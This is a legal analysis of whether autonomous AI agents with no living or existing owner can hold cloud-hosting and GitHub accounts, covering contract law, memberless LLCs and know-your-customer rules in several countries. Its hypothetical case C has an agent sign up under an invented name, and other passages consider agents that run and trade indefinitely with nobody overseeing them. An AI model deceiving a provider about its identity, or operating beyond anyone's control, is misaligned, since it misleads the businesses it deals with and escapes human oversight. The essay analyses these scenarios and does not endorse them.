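GitHub requires account holders to be human, so the agent in case C couldn't hold an account there. Inventing a name wouldn't break GitHub's rule on sign-up details, because a real name is optional on a free account. At AWS, the invented name is the most obvious breach, and being software is a problem only because software may not be able to make a contract.

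GitHub's rule is harder to apply to an account whose human has died. It restricts who may *create* an account, and a human created this one. But GitHub permits a machine account only if a human "is responsible" for it, in the present tense. After the man's death nobody is, so GitHub could argue that it no longer permits the account. This is a stronger argument than any in AWS's agreement. In case B, the account might even be safe. GitHub requires an individual, not a company, to accept the terms for a machine account. If the employee who did so is alive, she would still be responsible for the translator's GitHub account, even if she now works elsewhere.

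ClickUp, which makes project-management software, has such a rule in nearly identical words. ConductAtlas' *Account Must Be Registered by Human* (2026) reproduces ClickUp's clause and classes it as common, with a count of 273 out of 343 platforms. That count isn't believable, because the page's examples from other companies include a ban on disrupting other people's use of a medical website and a rule about linking to a legal database, neither of which concerns who opens an account. Copying is a likelier explanation for the similar wording, since GitHub publishes its terms under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

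Neither GitHub nor ClickUp mainly rents out servers. Among companies that do, AWS, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean have no such rule in their conditions for opening an account. Some smaller hosts come closer to having one, because they limit who can be a customer. Render, in a 2025 version of its terms, lets people use its service "only if you can form a binding contract". ComputeBox, a German server host, directs its offers at consumers and businesses, which it defines as natural persons, legal persons, and partnerships with legal capacity. Software is none of these. But a company can be a customer of either host, and neither clause requires a human to complete the sign-up.

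### Forbidden, or unable to qualify?

GitHub's ban on bot registrations and AWS's requirement that customers be legally able to make contracts both count against an agent that signs up for itself. GitHub's rule prohibits an act, so the agent could comply by not signing up. But if the law doesn't let software make contracts, the agent can't meet AWS's requirement however it behaves.

A sceptic could say that setting a condition agents can't meet is the same as forbidding them, just as a bar that admits only adults forbids children to come in. The sceptic has a point in cases C and D. An agent that can't truthfully make the statement about capacity has no right to the account, and it would be a stretch to call it permitted just because AWS never wrote the word "software".

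The distinction matters for cases A and B because the customer met the condition at the start. The man was an adult when he clicked "I Accept", and a statement of fact in a contract normally only has to be true when someone makes it, unless the contract requires the customer to keep it true. AWS's agreement doesn't require customers to remain able to contract for as long as the account is open. It lets AWS suspend businesses that close down, but has no equivalent term for people who die.

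The table applies AWS's terms to the four cases and adds the rules at other companies that would make the most difference.

| Case | AWS term | Who breaks it | From when | Stricter rules elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the man has died | No clear breach. The account needs a valid form of payment, so a frozen card with no replacement would be one | His estate, if anyone | The day the card stops working | DigitalOcean and OVHcloud require up-to-date details. GitHub wants a human who is responsible |
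| B: the company has dissolved | No clear breach by dissolving. AWS may suspend a customer that stops operating normally or enters dissolution | Nobody | AWS's power starts when normal business stops or the dissolution proceeding begins | DigitalOcean and OVHcloud require up-to-date details, and the company may have breached this before it ended |
| C: the agent invented a name | Accurate information, and probably the statement about capacity | Whoever released the agent, if the law treats the sign-up as that person's act. Otherwise it's doubtful that anyone does | Sign-up | GitHub bans registration by bots, though a real name is optional on free accounts |
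| D: the agent said it has no owner | Probably the statement about capacity | As in case C | Sign-up | GitHub bans registration by bots. Render requires the ability to form a binding contract |

The entries on who breaks a term are the least satisfying part of the table, because a contract assumes two parties and in each case the second is dead, dissolved or in doubt. Case C involves a breach in the sense that AWS received false information, but AWS might have nobody to enforce the agreement against.

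AWS could still choose to accept the agent in case D, since the condition protects AWS, which can waive it. But the agreement requires waivers to be in writing, and failing to enforce a term doesn't count as a waiver. AWS could take the translator's rent for five years, knowing that the translator had no owner, and still object later.

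## Can software with no owner make a binding contract?

Software can make a contract for a person or a company, but under current law it can't be a party to one. The agents that opened their own accounts (cases C and D) therefore probably have no contract with their provider, although a court might find that whoever launched them does. In cases A and B a real customer made the contract, and inheritance law or company law determines what happened to it. Much of this is untested, because the people who wrote the statutes assumed somebody would be using the software.

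### How software makes contracts for people

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It takes effect in a state only if that state enacts it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* follows UETA's main rule on software almost word for word. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that New York has its own electronic-signature law instead.

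UETA's term for this kind of software is an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without an individual reviewing what it does. Under section 14, the electronic agents "of the parties" can form a contract by dealing with each other, even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. Someone whose software clicks "I Accept" can't escape the contract just by proving that he was asleep at the time. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a human being.

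The words "of the parties" matter here because they distinguish the software from the parties. UETA defines a transaction as something between two or more persons. Its list of persons includes individuals, corporations, trusts, estates, partnerships and limited liability companies, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". UETA's separate definitions of computer programs and electronic agents weigh against counting the translator as such an entity, even though it engages in commerce. So do the official comments, which describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it, with no will of its own.

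The drafters anticipated something like today's agents. They wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The more natural reading is that a more capable program would still be an electronic agent and so would not meet the definition of a person, though a lawyer for the translator might use the passage to argue otherwise.

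The E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but explicitly requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The honest agent in case D has no such person, so it can't rely on this protection. That doesn't by itself make its contract void. Whether the contract is binding depends on ordinary contract law, which UETA also leaves in place.

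UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, took much the same position with modern AI in mind. Like UETA, its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, has no force until a legislature enacts it. The law covers systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Under article 7, the parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

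The official guide to the model law describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. UNCITRAL left the word "autonomous" out of the text in case it suggested that the systems had a will. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard clauses for businesses that contract through such systems. It circulated in May as a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. The clauses can help two businesses decide which of them is responsible for a program's mistake, but they don't provide a contracting party when the program has no owner.

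### Whose knowledge counts?

Contract law often depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to apply when two programs made the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that offered ether at about 10 bitcoin apiece whenever there were few or no other orders. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange began closing other customers' positions and buying ether for them at B2C2's price, which was far above the market. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

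The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts, although neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or on what terms. They drew on an English case about insurers who were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge. The English court had relied on Lord Denning's account of a ticket machine, in which the proprietor makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in.

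Quoine also argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had taken advantage of them. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. It considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, since a person who discovers a mistake and lets the program keep running may be exploiting it. The court rejected the argument because the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and because the programmer had no sinister motive.

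Everyone in *Quoine* knew who the parties were, and the court used the programmer's state of mind to establish what one of them knew. Treating the translator's programmer as the customer would be different, because it would supply a party where there is none.

The court also limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model generally doesn't, and it may have several programmers. The company that trained the model has probably never heard of the translator. The person who wrote the translator's instructions knows more, but may not have known that it would open an account with this provider. A court could reasonably start with what that person knew, though *Quoine* doesn't require it to.

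### Is the launcher the customer?

Suppose a man released the agent in case C or D with some money and instructions to find a server, and hasn't looked at it since. The provider would like to treat him as its customer. The most useful test is in UNCITRAL's guide, which attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, judged from the outside. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, and who benefited. The nature of the contract and the usual practice in the trade may also count.

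The launcher deployed the translator and chose its original settings. If he also takes a share of the profits, like the developers in Qu and colleagues' scheme, it looks very much like he is running a translation business. If he gave the translator away and earns nothing from it, the link is weaker, but he still told it to rent a server and would find it hard to deny using it for that purpose when it signed up.

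The launcher couldn't avoid attribution merely by saying that the sign-up surprised him, because article 7 rules out surprise as the sole ground for refusing it. But under an optional article of the model law, a provider can't rely on an action that the launcher couldn't reasonably have expected if the provider knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it. That might protect someone who built a translator to run on his laptop and later found that it had rented a server, but it wouldn't do much for someone who had told the software to rent one.

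The false name in case C doesn't necessarily prevent a contract either. In the 1897 English case *King's Norton Metal v Edridge*, a swindler ordered goods on the letterhead of a firm he had made up. The court held that the seller had made a contract with whoever wrote the letter, although the seller could have cancelled it for fraud. If the launcher told the translator to use an invented name, a provider could argue that the name was the launcher's alias.

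Case D is harder for the provider because the agent said there was nobody behind it. A provider that read this and opened the account anyway can't easily claim it thought it was dealing with the launcher. The provider might answer that the launcher can't avoid responsibility by having his own tool deny that he exists. That answer seems good if he is still taking the profits, but weaker if he gave up all control years ago.

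The largest gap in these texts is that they don't say how long a launcher stays responsible. UETA's comments describe a program that keeps working without further attention from the party that activated it, and they set no time limit. On that view, the translator remains the launcher's tool however long he ignores it. But UNCITRAL's rule refers to the person who "uses" the system, and it is hard to argue that the launcher still uses a translator he abandoned three years ago. If another agent started the translator, and a third agent started that one, the link between the translator and any person is even weaker.

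Winning this argument may not protect the person who launched the agent. Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that if an agent can't bind its user to a platform's terms, the platform may try to remove the agent or hold the developer directly liable for unauthorised access. They are lawyers advising on agents that have users, and even for those agents they consider the division of liability among developers, platforms and users unresolved.

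### If there is no contract

If a court can't connect the sign-up to anyone, the provider is the only party, and it can't make a contract with itself. An anonymous customer is different because there is still a person on the other side, even if nobody knows her name. UETA's comments give the example of a visitor who enters a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything, and conclude that no legal relationship arises. But if she clicks "agree" to a condition and then breaks it, the drafters think she should be held to it.

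The provider could probably keep the rent for the days it ran the server. Courts usually let someone who has paid under a void contract recover the money, minus the value of what he received. If the translator paid $40 in advance and used the server for 20 days at 80 cents a day, the provider has earned $16 and has no obvious right to the other $24.

But somebody has to ask for the $24, and the translator can't sue. The launcher could claim the money, but that would be strong evidence that the account was his too. The translator's clients have little claim to it, since they got the translations they paid for. So the provider would probably hold the balance until someone with a better claim appeared, possibly the state under a law on unclaimed property.

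A provider with no contract wouldn't owe the notice that its customer agreement promises, so it could switch the server off immediately. Software has no legal right to keep running, and a client who lost a half-finished translation would have no agreement with the provider to enforce. But if the person who launched the software turned out to be the customer, the notice terms would protect him. A careful provider would therefore give notice anyway, since it can seldom be sure that nobody is behind an account.

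A provider would not always want to win the argument that a contract with a program isn't binding, because the same agreement limits the provider's liability and makes the customer pay for losses. If the translator caused costly damage, the provider would much rather have a contract with the launcher than be free to ignore a contract with a program.

### When the customer dies

The man in case A made a valid contract, and his death probably didn't end it. Under the common law, most contracts survive a party's death unless they depend on something personal, such as a portrait painter's skill, and a server rental doesn't. The man's rights and debts pass to his estate, which UETA counts as a person.

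This remains true even if no heir or executor has done anything. In England, for example, the Public Trustee holds the property of someone who died without a will until a court appoints an administrator. If no relatives are entitled to inherit, the property eventually goes to the Crown. The law therefore assigns the translator's server contract to someone, even though the translator itself still has no owner.

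The provider can therefore keep the rent, which it earned under a valid agreement. It also has to give whatever notice the agreement requires before it cuts off the server, as it would for a living customer. AWS's ban on transfers doesn't obviously change this, because the estate takes over by operation of law.

The contracts the translator makes after his death are less clearly binding. It goes on accepting five orders a day, but a dead man can't be using it, and a person's offers often lapse when he dies, at least once the other side knows. An estate with nobody in charge hasn't chosen to run a translation business, although one could argue that it is now the user because it gets the surplus, which would come to about $480 in seven months at $2.30 a day.

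If an executor found the translator and let it run for another month, however, a court could easily treat the new orders as the estate's, because she would know what it was doing and would be keeping the proceeds. This resembles the point in *Quoine* about a person who learns what a program is doing and leaves it on, although that case did not involve a death.

The server contract mostly avoids this difficulty because AWS's agreement runs until someone ends it, so no new one is needed each month. But AWS treats continued use as agreement to changes in its policies. If it revises a policy a year after the man's death and the translator keeps running, it is unclear whether the estate has agreed. AWS could argue that the original contract allowed for changes and that the estate took it on those terms. The estate could reply that nobody with any authority has used the services since the man died.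 Both arguments are reasonable, and the statutes on electronic agents don't settle the question.

### When the customer is a dissolved company

A company that dissolves has no heirs, and the rules on what it leaves behind differ from place to place. Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three years so that it can sue, be sued and settle its affairs. The corporation may not carry on its old business during that time, but the translator in case B is doing so. The provider could send notices to the corporation and claim unpaid rent from it during those years, but it's doubtful whether the translator's new orders would bind the corporation.

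In England the company's remaining property and rights pass to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. These could include unspent credit with the provider, the translation program's code and the money in its wallet. The Crown doesn't automatically become liable for the server rent, and it can disclaim anything it doesn't want, which seems likely to include the rental contract.

It is less clear who owns money the translator earns later, because the English rule covers what the company held immediately before it dissolved. The Crown could claim these earnings by arguing that they come from software and a wallet that now belong to it. Its claim would probably be stronger than anyone else's, but this is an inference from the general rule, and the question is not settled for software that keeps trading.

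Under English law, a court can also restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years, and the company is then treated as having existed all along. Suppose the provider switched the translator off without notice in the second year, believing that it had no customer, and a former director had the company restored in the fifth. The provider would then be treated as having had a customer when it switched the translator off, and might be liable for breach of contract. Damages for the loss of $2.30 a day would be small, but the same rule applies to larger businesses.

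### A company with no human members

Someone who wanted the translator to hold a valid account after she had gone could try giving it a company first. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has been developing this idea for more than a decade. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin lets software control money without a bank account in anybody's name. He suggested that a limited liability company (LLC) with no members could give such software a legal form. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

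1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, which is its internal rulebook, requiring it to act as the software determines.
3. She transfers the software and any equipment to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

If this works, the LLC can sign AWS's agreement like any other entity that can make contracts. The translator would be the LLC's electronic agent, and UETA and the E-SIGN Act would apply without difficulty because there would be a legal person to bind. Strictly speaking, the translator would then have an owner, because the LLC would own it and answer for it, though nobody would own the LLC.

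Most of the disagreement is about the last step. Matt Scherer, another legal scholar, argues that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue once its only member had left, even if a literal reading of the statute might allow it, because the result is so far from what legislators intended. The uniform LLC act, on which a number of states base their law, gives him some support, since it dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But that rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so a founder could try to override it in the agreement.

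Bayern's other answer is to avoid having a company with no members. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has a member, and software runs them both. American corporations can't vote shares they hold in themselves through this kind of loop, but he finds no such ban in the typical LLC statute. Bayern (2019), writing on an Oxford law blog, also asked how an LLC without members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree.

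The two-company version seems the stronger of Bayern's proposals, because to reject it a court would have to disregard a membership that formally exists, though it might still do so. Bayern replies that lawyers once saw the one-person company as a loophole too, and that it is now common. He adds that success in one state would probably be enough, since other states generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

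Some critics accept the legal argument but dislike its consequences. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, contends that algorithms can lawfully control American LLCs and most kinds of company in most countries. This alarms him because such a company could build up wealth and do harm while hiding that software runs it, and could move to another jurisdiction if its home state tried to regulate it. His concerns are an argument for changing the law, but his account of what it currently allows rather supports Bayern's.

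Bayern's claim that the structure works rests mainly on his reading of the statutes. In 2019 he was still writing about what would follow if a single state's courts agreed with him. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he said these structures "already work today", though he conceded that everything in law is open to dispute. A court ruling that upheld a memberless company against a determined challenge would be much better evidence.

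A registry's acceptance of the LLC would show very little about whether an LLC can exist without members. The LLC has a human member when the founder files the papers, and many American states don't ask for the members' names anyway. LoPucki similarly complains that governments can't tell who controls the companies they charter. A registry could therefore list memberless companies without having decided to allow them. The question is more likely to come up when somebody has a reason to deny that the company exists, such as a provider that wants to recover a large unpaid bill from the founder.

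Even a valid company would have to file annual forms and pay fees, and if someone sued it and it didn't respond, it could lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend it. If the translator kept up with its orders but missed the annual filing, the state could dissolve the company, and the translator would be in the same position as the agent in case B.

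## Do know-your-customer laws require a provider to find a person?

American law doesn't require a provider to find a person behind an ordinary rented server. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it has apparently never adopted the rule. India, China and Russia do have binding identification duties for hosting companies, while the European Union has one for domain names only. Most of these duties apply at sign-up, so they are a serious obstacle for the agents that opened their own accounts (cases C and D). They are a much smaller obstacle in cases A and B, because the man who later died and the company that later dissolved both signed up while they still existed.

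### The American proposal

On 19 January 2021, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for customers of American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies. The concern was that foreign hackers rented American servers, launched attacks from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added provisions on foreign resellers of American cloud services and on foreigners who use those services to train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, combined both orders in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

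The proposal covers American companies that offer IaaS, including those that resell another company's servers, but not their foreign subsidiaries. Its definition of IaaS includes free trials, virtual servers and whole rented machines. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecoms reseller in the country in case they all also resell cloud services, which Commerce thought unlikely.

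Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, a set of procedures that would work roughly like this:

1. The provider collects every applicant's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, and means and source of payment, along with the internet addresses used to reach the account.
2. It works out from these details whether the customer, or anyone who owns or controls the customer, is foreign.
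3. It verifies the foreign ones, with or without documents, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they really are.
4. If it can't verify someone, it follows a written plan, which must include the point at which it would close the account.
5. It keeps the records for two years after the account was last accessed or closed.

For customers that are companies, the provider would have to look for human beings who are beneficial owners. The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual (a natural person) who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. A company might not have one. Bayern's company with no members would have no 25% owner, and if software really ran it, arguably nobody would be in substantial control either.

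A provider would also have to deal only with foreign resellers that ran a similar programme, and drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it didn't run one. A translator renting from a small foreign host could therefore face the American check indirectly, if the host got its machines from an American company.

### How the proposal would treat the translator

The proposal defines a foreign customer as a customer that is not a United States person. The agent in case D, which truthfully reports having no owner, isn't a person of any kind. If it could be a customer at all, a literal reading would make it a foreign one, even if it ran in Virginia and translated only for Texans.

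The provider would then need a reasonable belief about the agent's true identity. Correctly believing that there is no person behind the agent probably wouldn't be enough, because the 2021 order is about verifying the identity of a foreign *person*. A cautious provider would treat the application as a failed verification. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* lists what a provider might do in that situation, including refusing the account, opening a temporary, restricted one while it keeps trying to verify the customer, closing an existing account, or monitoring it more closely. The translator might get a restricted account for a few weeks, but further checks would not find an owner.

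In case C, a competent check should expose an invented foreign name. An invented American name is harder to detect, because providers would have to collect American customers' details but not verify them. Commerce evidently saw this problem, since it asked commenters whether the details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

If the dead man in case A was Canadian, the provider would have verified him when he signed up, and his death would not add anyone to the account. If his niece took over the account, she would be a new beneficial owner and would go through the same procedures he did.

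The rule on records could let the provider delete its evidence of who the man was while his translator is still paying rent. If nobody has logged in since he died, the two-year retention period might run out, though this depends on whether the translator's use of its key counts as access to the account. Commerce asked whether providers should collect the details again when a foreigner returns to an account inactive for more than two years. That wouldn't cover the translator's account, which has never been inactive.

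Good behaviour doesn't exempt a customer, because the provider must do the check before it has seen any behaviour. But a provider could apply for an exemption by showing that it had a sound programme for deterring abuse, and the 2021 order also lets Commerce exempt particular types of account or customer. An exempt provider could host the agent in case D without verifying anything. Commerce was willing to waive identification where a provider had another way to deter abuse, which suggests that it didn't see having a person behind every account as an end in itself.

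### The objections

Commerce had asked for views in September 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21 comments. The most basic objection was that the rule wouldn't work because malicious hackers know how to get past identity checks. Commerce summarised this objection without really rebutting it. The best reply is that a check that stops only careless criminals can still be worth having, but that depends on how many criminals are careless and how much the check burdens everyone else.

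Most commenters raised the issue of costs. Commerce conceded that some providers would face them and let each one design a programme to suit its size, products and risks, as several commenters had asked. Commenters disagreed about how much of the cloud industry to cover. Some wanted the broadest possible definition, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software and don't rent out servers. Commerce kept a wide definition of IaaS but accepted that foreign subsidiaries were outside the order. Commenters also cited European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by existing exemptions.

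In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick compared the checks proposed in the 2024 draft to those in the financial industry and called them potentially burdensome. They also pointed out that the definition of IaaS is broad enough to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors) and the services that look up domain names. An agency normally answers comments on a draft when it publishes the final rule, so Commerce has yet to respond to its critics.

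### Did Commerce adopt it?

Commerce expected to give providers up to a year to comply after it issued a final rule, but it seems never to have issued one. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers the agency's main actions up to the end of June 2026 and doesn't mention the rule. This omission is weak evidence, because the law firm was writing about export controls and had no particular reason to mention the rule.

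When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the draft rule's sections on foreign resellers and AI training. The basic identity check rests instead on an order Trump issued in 2021.

It is less certain whether the Department of Commerce has formally abandoned the proposal, since agencies can leave a draft open for years. Its 2026 agenda has a category for "long-term actions", which are rules it expects to do nothing about in the next twelve months, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The distinction matters little to a hosting company at present, because the proposal doesn't bind it in either case.

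Commerce has since adopted a different rule on cloud computing, and the two are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting in other countries the advanced chips they can't buy. Until then, the agency had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

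The new rule requires data centres, among others, to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more computing power than the one cheap server the translator rents.

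An ownerless agent that rented computing on that scale would be hard to classify under the rule because it has no headquarters or parent company. A data centre might conclude that the rule didn't apply to the agent, but that would be risky. Under export-control law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable and ignoring it, and a compliance officer would suspect a big customer that can't name an owner of hiding one.

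The agency has also made identity checks a condition of particular licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a buyer that receives certain advanced chips in China must screen its remote users. Conditions like this bind the companies that want the chips but don't create a general duty for hosts.

### Binding rules in other countries

India's rule is much more direct. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued by the government's computer emergency response team, apply to data centres and to providers of cloud services, virtual servers and virtual private networks. These companies must record each customer's validated name, validated address and contact numbers, purpose in hiring the service, and "ownership pattern". They must also record the period of hire, the internet addresses the customer uses, the email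 and internet addresses used to register, and the time of registration. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, describes CERT-In's directions as covering organisations that offer services in India, so they may apply to a host even if its machines are elsewhere. Two months after issuing the directions, CERT-In (2022) postponed the duty to validate names, addresses and numbers to 25 September 2022, so it started later than the rest.

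A provider could meet the requirement to record ownership in case D by writing "none", which would be accurate, even though this requirement looks like the one most likely to exclude an ownerless agent. Validating the agent's name and address is harder. The directions don't explain how a cloud company should validate a name. They list acceptable documents, such as a passport or driving licence, but only for cryptocurrency businesses. A provider with some freedom over its method still has to compare the name with something, and there is no register of unowned translation programs. The address is no easier to validate, since the closest thing the translator has to one is the provider's own data centre.

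The agent in case C has a name that looks right on the form, but proper validation should show that nobody by that name lives at the address.

In cases A and B, much depends on what "maintained" means. The directions require accurate information "which must be maintained" for five years after registration ends. This probably means that the provider must keep the records, because a duty to update them makes little sense for a customer who left four years ago. If it instead means that the provider must keep them up to date, the provider ought to notice eventually that its customer is dead.

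China's rule is stricter. Under its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, companies that offer server hosting, cloud services or domain registration must require users to give real identity information, and must refuse service to those who don't. In practice, a Chinese host asks for an identity document or a business registration. The agent in case D has neither, although one could argue that it has given real information about itself. A public website on a server in mainland China also needs an official filing that names an individual in charge of the site, even when the filer is a registered company. Of all these rules, the filing rule comes closest to requiring a provider to find a person.

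The Chinese law also requires a provider to verify a user again if it detects signs of fraud in the account, and the provider may have to restrict or suspend the service. The dull translator would give a provider little reason to do so.

Since December 2023, an amendment to Russia's law on information has allowed hosting companies to supply computing power only to identified people and organisations. The permitted methods of identification include the state's online services portal and a qualified electronic signature, both of which depend on an earlier official check. The agent in case C would have to impersonate a real person, which is much harder than inventing one, and the agent in case D could not use either method.

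Article 28 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, is a rule people sometimes cite on this question, but it covers domain names rather than servers. It requires the registries that run top-level domains and the companies that sell domain names to collect the name, email address and telephone number of whoever registers a domain, and to have procedures for verifying these details. The directive also requires cloud companies to secure their systems and report incidents, but not to identify their customers. The American proposal does cover servers, but it leaves out domain registration.

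The European rule would therefore apply to a translator in Frankfurt only if the translator registered its own domain name. The directive's introductory text recommends that sellers verify at least one way of contacting the registrant. A reply to an email shows that the address works, but not that a person is reading the messages. The same text suggests that sellers may run checks after registration as well as before, so a later check could draw attention to the dead man's domain even though his server had drawn none.

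| Rule | What the provider must do | Case C: invented name | Case D: openly ownerless | Checks after sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, not in force | Collect every customer's details and verify foreign customers | Should fail if the name is foreign. An American name may go unchecked | Probably a failed verification | When a new beneficial owner joins the account |
| US rule on remote access, 2026 | Investigate the ownership of customers for advanced computing | No practical effect on one small server | Same | Yes, because a change in who uses the chips can trigger the licence requirement |
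| India, 2022 | Validate names and contact details, and record ownership | Should fail validation | "No owner" is a possible entry, but the name and address are hard to validate | No clear duty |
| China, 2022 | Obtain real identity information or refuse service | Breaks the rule | Refusal is likely | When an account shows signs of fraud |
| Russia, 2023 | Identify customers before supplying computing power | Fails | Fails | Mainly a condition of getting the service |
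| EU, NIS2 article 28 | Collect and verify domain registration data. No such duty for servers | A false name is inaccurate data | A working mailbox may pass, but it's unclear whose name to enter | Possible, depending on the seller's procedures |

All of these laws regulate the provider. If an Indian host accepts the agent in case D without validating its name, only the host has broken the directions. But a provider that risks a penalty has a strong reason to turn the agent away.

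### When a bank has already checked the payer

Where no law makes a host identify its customers, a bank may already have identified them. The 2021 commenters told Commerce that American cloud companies collected no uniform set of details before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a means of payment. Anyone can get an email address, but a means of payment usually comes from a bank, and banks have to know their customers. In the United States, a bank must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and must verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief about who the person is. Commerce's draft rule for cloud companies uses the same test.

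The host never sees the bank's file. It learns that the payment went through, and perhaps that the billing address matched. The host therefore hasn't identified the customer, but if the server is later used in a crime, investigators can trace the payment through the card issuer to a person.

Tracing the payment may lead to someone other than the account holder. If the person who launched the agent in case C gave it his own card to use with the invented name, his bank knows who he is but the host doesn't. His paying for the account would also help the host argue that he is its real customer. In case D the agent could hardly have a bank card of its own, because banks open accounts only for people and organisations. It has to pay either with money that doesn't come from a bank or with somebody else's card, which would weaken its claim to have nobody behind it.

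Banks also keep monitoring their customers after opening an account, which most hosts have no duty to do. So in case A, the man's bank will probably react to his death before the host does.

Cryptocurrency can break this chain, because software can create a wallet without opening an account with any company. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money normally have to identify their users. India's directions, for instance, require exchanges and companies that hold wallets for other people to keep identity information for five years, along with records detailed enough to reconstruct each transaction. But the translator in case D could take $1.50 from a client in cryptocurrency and spend it on server rent without using an exchange. Even if the client bought the coins on an exchange that checked the client's identity, nobody would have checked the translator's.

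American regulators have proposed identity checks for issuers of stablecoins, which some hosts accept. According to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), the Treasury's financial-crime unit and four banking regulators proposed in June 2026 that issuers of payment stablecoins verify their account holders. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) lists this among several proposals for issuers, including one on sanctions compliance. The effect on the translator would probably be small. Someone who receives a stablecoin from a client and keeps it in his own wallet hasn't necessarily opened an account with the issuer, much as someone handed a banknote hasn't opened an account with the central bank.

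### Sanctions screening

Sanctions law already applies to every American host. Sanctions screening checks that a customer isn't one of the people, companies or places that the government has put off limits, whereas identification establishes who the customer is. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) points out that the proposed identity checks would add to existing sanctions and export-control duties. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* also treats the know-your-customer practices that companies have built up under those older rules as separate from the proposed checks.

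American sanctions prohibit dealing with certain parties, but they contain no general requirement to identify customers. A company that unknowingly deals with a prohibited party can still owe a civil penalty, so companies screen the names and addresses they have. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 to settle claims that it had served customers in sanctioned places, among other violations. Its software had missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it was searching for the spelling "Crimea".

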